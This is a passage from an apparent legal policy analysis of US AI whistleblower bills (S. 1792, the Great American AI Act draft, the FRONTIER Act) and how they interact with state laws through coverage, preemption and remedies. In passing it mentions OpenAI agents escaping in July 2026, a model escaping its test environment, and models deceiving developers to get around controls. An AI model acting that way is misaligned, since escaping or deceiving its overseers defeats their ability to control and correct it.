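A court hearing a claim under the bill would not have to choose between two states' laws. The evaluator who works from home in Austin would have the same federal claim as her colleague at headquarters in San Francisco. She would not need to find out where executives were when they decided to fire her, and the company could not remove the claim by writing Texas law into her contract. The bill would help the researcher in Atlanta as much as it would help the evaluator.

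Protection would still vary somewhat by location. The bill and Sarbanes-Oxley both take their rules of proof from the same airline whistleblower law, so the disagreement among federal appeals courts over what counts as a contributing factor would probably carry over to the bill and put workers in New York at a disadvantage.

The bill also does not mention work abroad. Under the presumption against extraterritoriality, a court would probably hold that the bill does not protect a researcher in London, even if her employer is American.

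### Reports of federal violations

The bill protects reports about an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation can be a breach of any federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI, which covers much more than fraud. For example, an employee who reported the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents could argue under the bill that she reasonably suspected a federal computer crime. Sarbanes-Oxley probably would not cover that report, even at a listed company.

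The bill would protect reports about violations of federal law, but not state law. A large developer that breaks its own safety framework violates California's SB 53 but not necessarily any federal law. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a critique from two non-profit groups that want a stronger bill, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend adding state AI laws. They point out that the federal whistleblower statute for civil servants protects reports about violations of "any law".

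The proposed federal law would matter most to people outside the states with AI laws. Suppose an engineer in Austin reports that his San Francisco employer skipped a biological-weapons test it had promised in its framework. The bill as written might protect him, because skipping the test could be a failure to respond to a danger. If he reports only that the company did not publish a transparency report, he would probably have no federal claim.

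### The condition attached to reports of danger

The other kind of AI violation is "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. No law has to be broken, and there is no minimum number of deaths.

The words "substantial and specific danger" come from the law for federal employees, so judges have had decades to interpret them. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered the case of a U.S. Park Police chief who had told a newspaper that understaffing endangered the public. The court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. LawAI's tester would have a strong case that the harm is serious, and her results are evidence that it is likely. A colleague who fears that a future system will escape human control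 would have difficulty showing that the harm is likely or that it could happen soon.

The law for federal employees has no condition about how anyone responded to the danger. Gitau and colleagues call the bill's added condition unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete it. They argue that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so an employer could cite almost any step it had taken, however cosmetic.

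The burden of proof is somewhat lighter than they suggest. The bill protects reports of conduct that a worker "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, so she would have to show only that she had good reason to think the response was inadequate. LawAI's tester could do this easily, because her company knew about the results and released the model anyway.

The condition causes more trouble for someone who warns the company early. Suppose the tester finds the danger on Monday, emails her manager that afternoon and loses her job on Tuesday. The company had not had a chance to respond when she sent the email, so its lawyers could argue that she had no failure to report. A judge might reject this argument because accepting it would punish the people who warn their employers fastest, but a worker could not count on that. Deleting the condition would remove the problem.

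Some descriptions of the bill leave out this condition. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes it as protecting people who report "substantial and specific dangers", and Sayidali and colleagues describe it similarly. An employee who relied on either description would not know to record how her managers reacted.

### Security vulnerabilities

An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire emerging AI technology, by theft or other means. An employee who reports that her company stores its model weights on a poorly protected server would qualify. She would not have to show that a theft had happened or that the model was dangerous. The condition about the company's response would not apply.

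The protection covers only systems at or above the state of the art at the time of the lapse. If the weights belong to an older model, the employer could argue that nobody needed to steal it because better models were available. The definition also concerns acquisition by a person or foreign entity. A model that escapes its test environment on its own has not obviously been acquired by anyone, so an employee who foresaw OpenAI's incident in July would have done better to report it as a danger.

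### Who can receive a report

The bill would protect workers who report to the U.S. attorney general, a regulatory official or agency, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect workers who report inside the company to a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believe has authority to deal with the problem. People who start, testify in or assist with official investigations would be protected too.

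Gitau and colleagues recommend adding state regulators and attorneys general to this list. The bill may already include them, because it refers to a regulatory or law enforcement agency without the word "federal" that Sarbanes-Oxley uses. A worker who used the New York attorney general's portal would therefore have a reasonable argument for federal protection, though she would be safer if she also told a federal agency.

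Unlike New York's general statute, the bill does not require a worker to tell her employer before she goes to the government. She might do so anyway because of the condition about the company's response, since a written warning that a manager ignored is good evidence that the company failed to respond.

The bill does not protect disclosures to the press or the public. Gitau and colleagues would protect them when official channels have failed, when a danger is imminent and serious, or when reporting through those channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. They describe direct public disclosure by employees as unprecedented in the United States, but federal employees already have some protection for it, as in *Chambers*, where the police chief had spoken to *The Washington Post*. Extending that protection to employees of AI companies would carry greater risks of misuse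 and of exposing trade secrets.

The bill does not expressly protect workers who refuse to break the law or who help a colleague prepare a report before any investigation begins. Gitau and colleagues propose adding protections for both.

The bill protects only a "lawful act", which could also leave some reports of danger unprotected. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not cover reports of danger alone. If LawAI's tester sent confidential results to a federal agency, her company could argue that she had misused trade secrets and so had not acted lawfully. She could answer that Congress is unlikely to have invited reports of danger while letting companies punish people for making them. An explicit immunity for these reports would settle the question.

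### From a complaint to a lawsuit

A worker who suffers retaliation would first have to complain to the Secretary of Labor, who would apply Sarbanes-Oxley's two-step test of proof. If the Labor Department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

The bill's time limits are ambiguous. It bars lawsuits filed more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the worker learned the important facts, and sets an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as giving the worker whichever of the first two periods ends later. The ten-year limit supports their reading, because it would be pointless if six years were always the maximum. But the text could also mean that a lawsuit is barred once either period has ended.

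Both periods apply only to the lawsuit. Before suing, a worker must file a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint but adopts the procedures of the airline whistleblower law, which gives workers 90 days. An engineer who had heard that she had six years could miss this deadline and lose her claim. Sarbanes-Oxley gives workers 180 days, and Congress could add the same period to this bill.

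The procedures borrowed from the airline law also help workers by letting them get their jobs back while their cases continue, as Gitau and colleagues recommend. The Labor Department can order this after an initial finding in the worker's favour, although federal courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such orders in Sarbanes-Oxley cases.

Speed matters most to workers on visas. A foreign engineer on an H-1B visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship, usually has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing her job. She might have to leave the country well before she could sue. Gitau and colleagues would let such workers stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while a complaint is pending. This would address a serious deterrent to reporting, but it would also bring immigration policy into a labor bill, which could reduce support for the bill.

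They also want courts to presume that punishing an employee within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise, as California does under SB 497. An employee who expects to be fired could try to exploit this by making a report first, but the employer could still defeat her claim with records showing that it had already decided to dismiss her.

### What a successful worker would receive

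A worker who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. The Dodd-Frank Act also provides double back pay, which is more than Sarbanes-Oxley provides. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that the bill, unlike the SEC's award program, would not give whistleblowers a share of any penalty.

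The proposed law also sets no separate penalty for employers, so a company's main cost would be what it owes to workers who sue. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, or up to $100 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. They also propose prison terms of up to one year for individuals who knowingly retaliate, or up to five years if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger. The fines would make retaliation expensive even for the largest developers. Employers would probably strongly oppose the prison terms, and Gitau and colleagues themselves expect few prosecutions.

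### Three gaps in the bill

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but identify three ways in which AI companies could still keep people quiet.

The first gap concerns confidentiality agreements. Under the bill, no contract could waive a worker's rights or force her into arbitration before she seeks relief. This helps a worker who has already made a report, but does much less for a researcher who is still deciding whether to speak and believes her agreement forbids it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The report found that sweeping agreements discourage employees from reporting even when the agreements are unenforceable, because employees do not know they can't be enforced.

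One proposal is for Congress to copy the SEC's ban on silencing agreements, Rule 21F-17. An agency would need to enforce the ban, because an employee silenced by her contract usually still has her job and is unlikely to file a complaint about a clause she believes is valid. Under the current bill, the Labor Department acts only when a worker complains, and it cannot fine the company. The ban would therefore work much better if Congress also added civil penalties.

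The second gap is that the bill would not protect academics and independent testers whom AI companies rely on but do not pay. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays for work, so these outsiders would have no claim if a developer cut off their access to a model after an unwelcome report.

Employees of outside testing firms would have only partial protection. Their firm could not punish them for telling a regulator about a developer's model. But the bill would protect internal reports only when they go to someone who works for the employee's own employer, so a tester who warned the developer's safety team directly might not be protected. If the developer responded by ending its partnership with the firm, she would struggle to hold the developer liable because it had never employed her.

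Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a company has given access to a non-public system or safety information under a written agreement. This would cover most invited testers but not researchers who investigate a public product on their own. Developers could reasonably worry about lawsuits whenever they end a tester's access, and some might respond by inviting fewer outsiders. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking a company's terms of service can be a fair reason to end someone's access. Courts would have to distinguish those cases from retaliation, as they already do when employers cite misconduct.

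The third gap is that the bill does not specify whether "back pay" includes equity. According to self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite, the median Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If such an engineer received half her pay in equity and was out of work for a year, double back pay on her cash salary alone would come to about $557,000, only as much as she would have earned by keeping her job. If equity counted, she would receive about $1.1 million.

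A court could still award lost shares as ordinary compensation, but it might treat the value of unvested shares in a private company as too speculative. Private companies also often control when staff can sell their shares, which gives them further leverage. Anthropic's shares have had a public market since it listed in November 2026, so this problem is now greater at OpenAI. Sayidali and colleagues propose one sentence that would expressly define taking back equity as retaliation. This simple change would address the threat that Daniel Kokotajlo faced when he left OpenAI.

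### Objections from employers

*Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, warns that companies might have to revise their reporting channels, confidentiality agreements and training. It advises them to keep thorough records showing that any punishment was fair and consistent. This would be a modest burden for a large developer but a heavier one for small firms that merely use AI, because the bill has no exemption for small companies.

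The business groups that opposed SB 53 made a stronger argument, that researchers can disagree about which dangers are "specific and substantial". This objection applies more strongly to S. 1792, which uses nearly the same words but doesn't require a catastrophic risk. The phrase has a long history in cases about federal employees, which partly answers the objection. "Appropriately respond" has no such history, and a jury might find a careful response inadequate, so employers have as much reason as workers to want clearer wording.

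### The defence bill amendment

Senator Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but S. 1792 is before the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which decides whether to advance it. In June 2026 he tried another route, submitting amendment 6115 with Senator Chris Coons to the defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 (Congressional Record, June 24, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as nearly identical to S. 1792.

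Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year, so an amendment to it can become law without a separate vote in the labor committee. But submitting an amendment is easy, and senators submitted more than 200 others the same day as this one. The Senate ordered this amendment "to lie on the table", which means senators could call it up later.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would regulate frontier developers nationally and limit some state AI laws for three years. Obernolte had also introduced the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

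The draft's whistleblower provision, section 113, appears to be narrower than S. 1792. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says it protects employees and independent contractors who lawfully report "a violation of federal AI law", and does not mention reports of danger. If the summary is complete, LawAI's tester would have no claim under section 113 unless the release broke a federal rule. However, S. 1792 uses the term "AI violation" for failures to respond to dangers as well as breaches of law. If the draft defines violations the same way, it would protect more reports than its summary suggests.

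| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act, according to its sponsors' summary |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees and independent contractors, current and former | Employees and independent contractors |
| Violations | Any federal law, if connected with AI | Federal AI law |
| Dangers that break no law | Yes, if someone failed to respond appropriately | Not mentioned |
| Security lapses that break no law | Yes, for state-of-the-art systems | Not mentioned |
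| Back pay | Double, with interest | Double, with interest |
| New safety duties for developers | None | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits |

The draft would create many more federal violations to report. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An engineer in Texas who learned that his company had skipped a promised test could then report a breach of federal law. Under S. 1792 alone, he would have to argue that skipping the test was a failure to respond to a danger.

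Under the draft text of *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the section that imposes these duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Workers could then have far fewer federal violations to report, even if section 113 remained in force.

The draft would do more than S. 1792 for some outsiders. Developers would have to hire licensed auditors and give them access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The auditors would report any deficiencies to the federal center, so they would depend less on whistleblower protection. Unpaid testers and academics would not have these rights.

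The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents the draft as turning leading state whistleblower laws into nationwide standards. That would be true for an employee in Texas who reports a violation, but if section 113 covers only violations, it would not be true for reports of danger, some of which California, New York and Illinois already protect.

### Where the proposals stand

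S. 1792 has made little progress in committee. Grassley introduced it on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the Senate referred it to the labor committee the same day. Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page on a legislation-tracking site, listed no votes or further action as of May 21, 2026. The House version, H.R. 3460, went to the Committee on Education and Workforce, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

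The bill has stalled despite support from both parties. Elissa Slotkin became its fourth Democratic sponsor after it was introduced, according to BillTrack50. In June 2025, 22 groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the National Employment Law Project, wrote to the labor committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley.

The Great American AI Act faces more resistance. The law firm ArentFox Schiff reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass the House or even leave committee, because some companies and members of Congress opposed it. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that a safety group criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. These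 objections concern the whole draft, and its whistleblower section might attract more support on its own.

Members of Congress have also been working on other AI legislation. In August 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who had helped release the Great American AI Act, wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). A broad AI law could include whistleblower protections, but passing them would then depend on agreement about much more contentious subjects.

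S. 1792 and its House version will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Unless Congress enacts their protections before then, supporters will have to introduce a new bill and restart the committee process. The new bill could remove the condition about the company's response and give workers more than 90 days to complain.

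## Would a federal law replace the state laws or add to them?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably add to the state laws without replacing any of them. The Great American AI Act draft would suspend state rules on how companies develop AI models, and it might also suspend some of the states' new whistleblower protections. General statutes such as California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 should remain in force under either proposal.

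### How federal law displaces state law

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state laws expressly by including a clause that specifies which ones are overridden. Without such a clause, a court can still find conflict preemption if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. Occasionally, a court finds that Congress has taken over regulation of an entire field, which bars states from regulating it at all.

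Congress also chooses whether a federal law sets a minimum that states may exceed (a floor), as the federal minimum wage does, or bars states from adding protections (a ceiling). Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a floor because it preserves workers' rights under state law.

A federal minimum that left state laws in place would help AI whistleblowers in Texas and Georgia without reducing anyone else's protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers a report of danger only if someone failed to respond appropriately, a condition that New York and Illinois do not impose. If Congress made the bill override stronger state protections, workers in those two states would lose protection for some early warnings.

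### What happened in the nuclear and airline industries

Vera English, a laboratory technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, complained to managers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that co-workers were not cleaning up radioactive spills. In 1984, to prove her point, she left another shift's uranium contamination on a work table and marked it with red tape. The company fired her for not cleaning it up. The federal nuclear whistleblower law gave her 30 days to file a complaint, and the Secretary of Labor dismissed hers as too late. She then sued under North Carolina law for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

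In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let an employee's state claim against General Electric go ahead. The federal government controls the field of nuclear safety, but the Court held that a lawsuit by a punished employee affects safety decisions too indirectly to fall within that field. General Electric also argued that the state claim conflicted with the federal whistleblower law, which had a short deadline, did not generally offer punitive damages and excluded workers who deliberately caused a violation. The Court rejected the argument that Congress meant any of these limits to stop states from offering a further remedy. The nuclear law had no clause preserving employees' rights under state law until Congress added one in 1992.

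The airline cases were harder because the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 expressly bars states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. In *Botz v. Omni Air International* (2002), a flight attendant refused an assignment that she believed broke federal safety rules. The federal appeals court in St. Louis held that the 1978 act displaced her claim under Minnesota's whistleblower statute because refusals like hers could ground flights. The court also saw the federal airline whistleblower law of 2000 as evidence that Congress wanted a single national system.

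The appeals court in Atlanta disagreed a year later. In *Branche v. AirTran Airways* (2003), an aircraft inspector had reported a safety violation to the Federal Aviation Administration. The court let him use Florida's whistleblower statute, reasoning that a report made after the event doesn't interrupt any service to passengers. In *Watson v. Air Methods* (2017), fifteen years after *Botz*, the full appeals court in St. Louis overruled that decision on this point, which largely ended the split in workers' favour. In the meantime, airline workers in Minnesota had fewer rights than those in Florida because of a federal clause that doesn't mention whistleblowers.

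### If Congress passed only the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act appears to contain neither a clause that overrides state law nor one like Sarbanes-Oxley's that preserves it. Under *English v. General Electric*, the state laws should remain in force without either clause. A developer can comply with both the federal bill and SB 53 by not retaliating against any whistleblower.

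An employer would have to argue that broader state protection interferes with a balance that Congress struck. Such an argument succeeded in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit over a missing airbag conflicted with a federal rule that deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices. But the employer would need evidence that Congress wanted companies to stay free to punish the workers whom the bill leaves out, and a bill that exists to protect whistleblowers is poor evidence of that. Still, *Botz* shows that a court can read a federal whistleblower law this way. Congress could prevent the argument by copying one sentence from Sarbanes-Oxley.

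### From the moratorium to section 121

Other proposals in Congress would expressly preempt state AI laws. The broadest was a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget package. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models and systems, with an exception for laws that make AI easier to build or use. Its supporters offered to shorten it to five years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the package.

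The margin overstates the Senate's opposition to preemption. The moratorium that nearly every senator rejected was a long ban on state laws with little federal regulation in exchange. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who offered the amendment that removed it, later proposed a federal AI law. Loring (2026), in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, describes her proposal as a comprehensive framework that would preempt certain state laws.

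The Great American AI Act draft would limit state laws in exchange for federal safety duties on developers. Section 121 would bar states for three years from creating or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defines development as "acts performed or directed by a developer" before a model's deployment, including training the model and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds for release (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

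The section-by-section summary on Obernolte's website lists exceptions to Section 121 for laws of general applicability, common law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. The exception for common law remedies would preserve court-made claims such as wrongful discharge in Washington state.

The clause's reach is uncertain because no existing preemption statute uses the words "specifically regulating". Bullock reports that some commentators think it would displace only SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but he doubts that a court would read it so narrowly. He would accept a trade limited to those three laws, and suggests that the sponsors amend the clause if they intend to displace only those.

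### Would the whistleblower provisions survive?

Section 121 would likely preempt SB 53's safety duties, but there are reasonable arguments on both sides about whether it would also preempt the law's whistleblower chapter.

A developer would argue that the chapter is not a law of general applicability because it applies only to companies that train very large models. The covered employees are mostly people who assess risk, and the draft treats evaluating a model before release as part of development. SB 53 also requires large developers to investigate these employees' anonymous reports and brief directors on them. The developer could argue that such rules specifically regulate how it decides whether a model is safe to release. It could also cite the Bloomberg Government op-ed *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, in which the draft's two sponsors list whistleblower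 protections among the states' efforts and then object that AI risks "don't stop at state lines".

The worker would answer that a ban on retaliation regulates employment, since her company can train, test and release the same models whether or not it may fire her for objecting. *English* supports her because the Supreme Court separated a nuclear worker's retaliation claim from the regulation of nuclear safety. *Branche* also supports her, and the airline clause in that case was broader than section 121, because a law can be "related to" a service without specifically regulating it. The traditional presumption that Congress does not lightly displace state law would help her less, because in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) the Supreme Court declined to apply it to a statute with an express preemption clause.

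LawAI's tester could also rely on the exception for deployment, because she is reporting a danger from a model already in use. But if a court accepted only this argument, a warning sent the week before release might be unprotected because it would concern development, even though it could do far more good than one sent a week later.

The worker has the better argument on whether state protections against retaliation would survive a federal law. SB 53's internal reporting channel is more vulnerable to preemption, because it requires a company to do something with the safety concerns it receives.

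Connecticut's SB 5 may be the easiest of the three to defend. It imposes no safety framework on frontier developers and is mostly about other subjects, so a company would struggle to present its whistleblower section as part of a scheme for regulating model development. But the section does single out frontier developers, so a federal law could still override it.

Section 20 of Illinois's SB 315 raises the same question as SB 53, but Illinois workers have less to lose. The state's general Whistleblower Act already protects reports of substantial and specific danger, and section 121 would not affect that protection. Subsection 15(e), which SB 315 adds to the act, protects only disclosures of violations of the new AI law, so it would protect little while section 121 suspended that law's duties.

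California's section 1102.5 should survive easily. It applies to employers in every industry and to violations of any law, so it doesn't specifically regulate AI development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft expressly exempts rules of "general applicability". New York's section 740 and Connecticut's two general statutes should survive for the same reason.

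Californians would therefore lose the most if courts side with the companies. LawAI's tester in San Francisco would lose SB 53's protection for reports of danger, and section 1102.5 covers only violations. The draft's own whistleblower provision, section 113, would not replace that protection because it covers reports of "AI violations", which DLA Piper says means violations of federal law or regulations, with no separate category for danger. The same tester in New York or Chicago would keep her state claim.

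Bullock calls the lack of protection for people who report danger a serious defect and thinks section 113 adds little, because state laws already protect people who report violations. California, where most of the relevant employees live, does protect them, but Texas has no general protection for private-sector workers who report violations, so section 113 would add protection there. Bullock also says Trahan's office seemed willing to improve the provision.

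### When the safety duties fall

Even if every whistleblower provision survived, section 121 would change what workers could report. An engineer in California who learns that his company skipped a biological-weapons test it had promised can now report a violation of SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects him. If federal law displaced the duty to follow the framework, skipping the test would no longer violate any enforceable state rule. He could argue that he reasonably believed the rule still applied, but that would be hard to defend once the change was well known.

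The draft would replace many of the lost duties with federal ones. Section 1102.5 covers violations of both federal and state law, so the engineer could report that his company had broken its federal framework and still sue under California law. Federal duties might also give him more to report. SB 53 lets companies set their own standards, and Bullock describes xAI's framework as "barebones". The draft would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for these frameworks, and violations are easier to detect when a company has to make specific commitments.

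The federal draft would not cover everything that SB 53 covers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, its list of critical safety incidents omits cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A researcher who found that her company had hidden such an incident may be able to report a violation of SB 53 today, but might not have a violation to report under the draft. The draft is broader in other ways. Its definition of catastrophic risk does not require all the casualties or damage to come from a single incident, and its definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm.

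General consumer-protection and securities laws would also remain in force, so an employee could still report a company that lied to customers or investors about its tests.

The preemption clause and the main federal duties would both expire after three years. State duties could then apply again, unless the states had repealed them or Congress had renewed the preemption clause. An employee planning a report near the expiry date would need to check which rules applied when the company acted.

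### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which went to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte's office presents it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

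Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside auditing, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. A court would probably apply this bar to existing laws too, even though "new" might spare them if read literally, because a July summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets.

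A ban on retaliation falls outside all three areas, so the whistleblower provisions of the state AI laws are much more likely to survive under the FRONTIER Act than under section 121. But the bill would not itself protect workers. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new rules.

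ARI also objects that the preemption would start at once and never expire. The immediate start could leave a gap in workers' protection. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give large developers a year after enactment to adopt their federal frameworks. If the bill displaced SB 53's framework duty on the first day, a company could break its published safety promises for months without violating either law. An engineer who reported a skipped test during that year would have to point to some other violation, such as a false statement to customers.

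After the first year, his protection would depend on his state. In California, section 1102.5 would cover his report of a federal violation. In Texas, the company could fire him for reporting the same violation unless another federal statute protected him.

The bill would also change which companies must have a framework and could therefore violate one. SB 53 imposes the duty on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would instead impose it on those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A heavily funded laboratory with few customers could gain duties that it does not have in California, while a high-revenue company that spends less on AI could lose them.

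| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| General state whistleblower laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Whistleblower provisions in state AI laws | Probably remain | Disputed | Probably remain |
| State safety duties for frontier developers | Remain | Suspended for three years | Displaced with no end date |
| New federal protection for workers | Reports of violations and some dangers | Reports of violations | None |

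The sponsors may no longer agree on a ceiling. On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the summary calls for "floor preemption", which would leave state laws in force where they are more protective than the bill. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves this approach's prospects.

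A federal floor would still cause disputes over which law is more protective. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while SB 53 and the Great American AI Act draft usually allow 15 days. If the final bill also allowed 15 days, the shorter state deadlines would presumably remain in force. The comparison would be harder if a state required faster reports of fewer kinds of incident. Someone reporting a missed state deadline should not have to work out which law is more protective first, and usually would not have to under a statute that protects reasonable beliefs.

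### The executive order and the lawsuits

President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

The order did not cancel any state law. A president can direct federal officials, but only the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress, or a regulation authorised by Congress can preempt state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), raised this objection within days of the order. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, and its whistleblower protections have applied since then.

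The administration appears to accept that it needs Congress for a general ban. In March 2026 it published recommendations for legislation, arguing that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. But it did not ask Congress to preempt every state law that touches AI, and it specifically spared general child-protection laws.

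According to Broadband Breakfast, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments in July 2026 on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Even if the commission's theory succeeded against rules on what AI systems may produce, it would apply poorly to whistleblower laws, which don't require a company to change a model's answers.

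Courts have had little chance to test these theories. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), the threat to broadband money led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, even though the Commerce Department had missed its 90-day deadline for listing the "onerous" laws. The pressure can therefore prevent new state protections without invalidating existing ones, although MultiState found that state AI legislation was still increasing.

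### Bringing state and federal claims together

A worker can usually bring state and federal claims over the same firing. Suppose a safety tester at Anthropic in San Francisco tells the SEC and her manager that a released model is dangerous and that the company lied to investors about its tests. If the company fires her for this, she could sue under Sarbanes-Oxley because she reported fraud, under section 1102.5 because she reported a violation, and under SB 53 because she warned about the danger. A federal court can hear all three claims because they arise from the same facts. A jury that doubts her fraud claim might still accept that the company fired her over the danger.

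Congress can require workers to choose which law to use. The federal railroad whistleblower law, for example, does not let an employee seek protection under both it and another law for the same unlawful act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act should therefore make clear that a worker who files a federal complaint keeps her state claim.

Each claim has its own deadline, and the state deadlines may keep running while the Labor Department considers the tester's Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. In *Johnson v. Railway Express Agency* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a complaint to the federal employment discrimination agency did not pause the deadline for a separate civil rights claim. A worker in Connecticut, where the general statute allows only 90 days, could lose her state claim long before the Labor Department finished with her federal one. Vera English, by contrast, missed the federal deadline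 but kept her state claim.

A loss in one proceeding can also end the other. In *Murray v. Alaska Airlines* (2010), an airline quality auditor complained to the Labor Department under the airline whistleblower law. The department's investigator found that his safety reports had not caused his dismissal, and he did not ask for a hearing. The California Supreme Court held that this finding barred him from arguing otherwise in a later state-law case, although no judge had heard his evidence. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act borrows the airline law's procedures, so an AI worker could be barred in the same way. A worker who receives an unfavourable finding therefore has reason to request a hearing before the deadline, even if she would rather concentrate on her state claim.

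An arbitration agreement can split a case in two. Sarbanes-Oxley lets the Anthropic tester keep her fraud claim in court, but the company could probably send her SB 53 claim to a private arbitrator if she had signed one. The Supreme Court held in *Dean Witter Reynolds v. Byrd* (1985) that courts must enforce such agreements even when this produces two overlapping cases. She might then have to prove the same retaliation twice, and the public could learn about the alleged fraud without learning about the dangerous model.

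A worker who wins on several claims cannot collect the same lost wages under each one, but she can still benefit from the most generous parts of each law. If Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and left state law alone, she could seek double back pay under the federal act and a temporary order under SB 53 to get her job back while the case continued.

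## What would consistent protection require?

Consistent protection would protect the same kind of worker equally for the same report, wherever she worked. American law does not do this. A safety evaluator who reports a dangerous but lawful release has a good claim in New York or Chicago, but in Austin she must persuade a court that California's law covers her.

Consistent protection can still be weak. If every state adopted Texas's rules, AI workers across the country would be equally exposed to retaliation. Anyone proposing a national standard therefore has to decide how much protection it should provide as well as where it should apply.

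### The terms that would have to match

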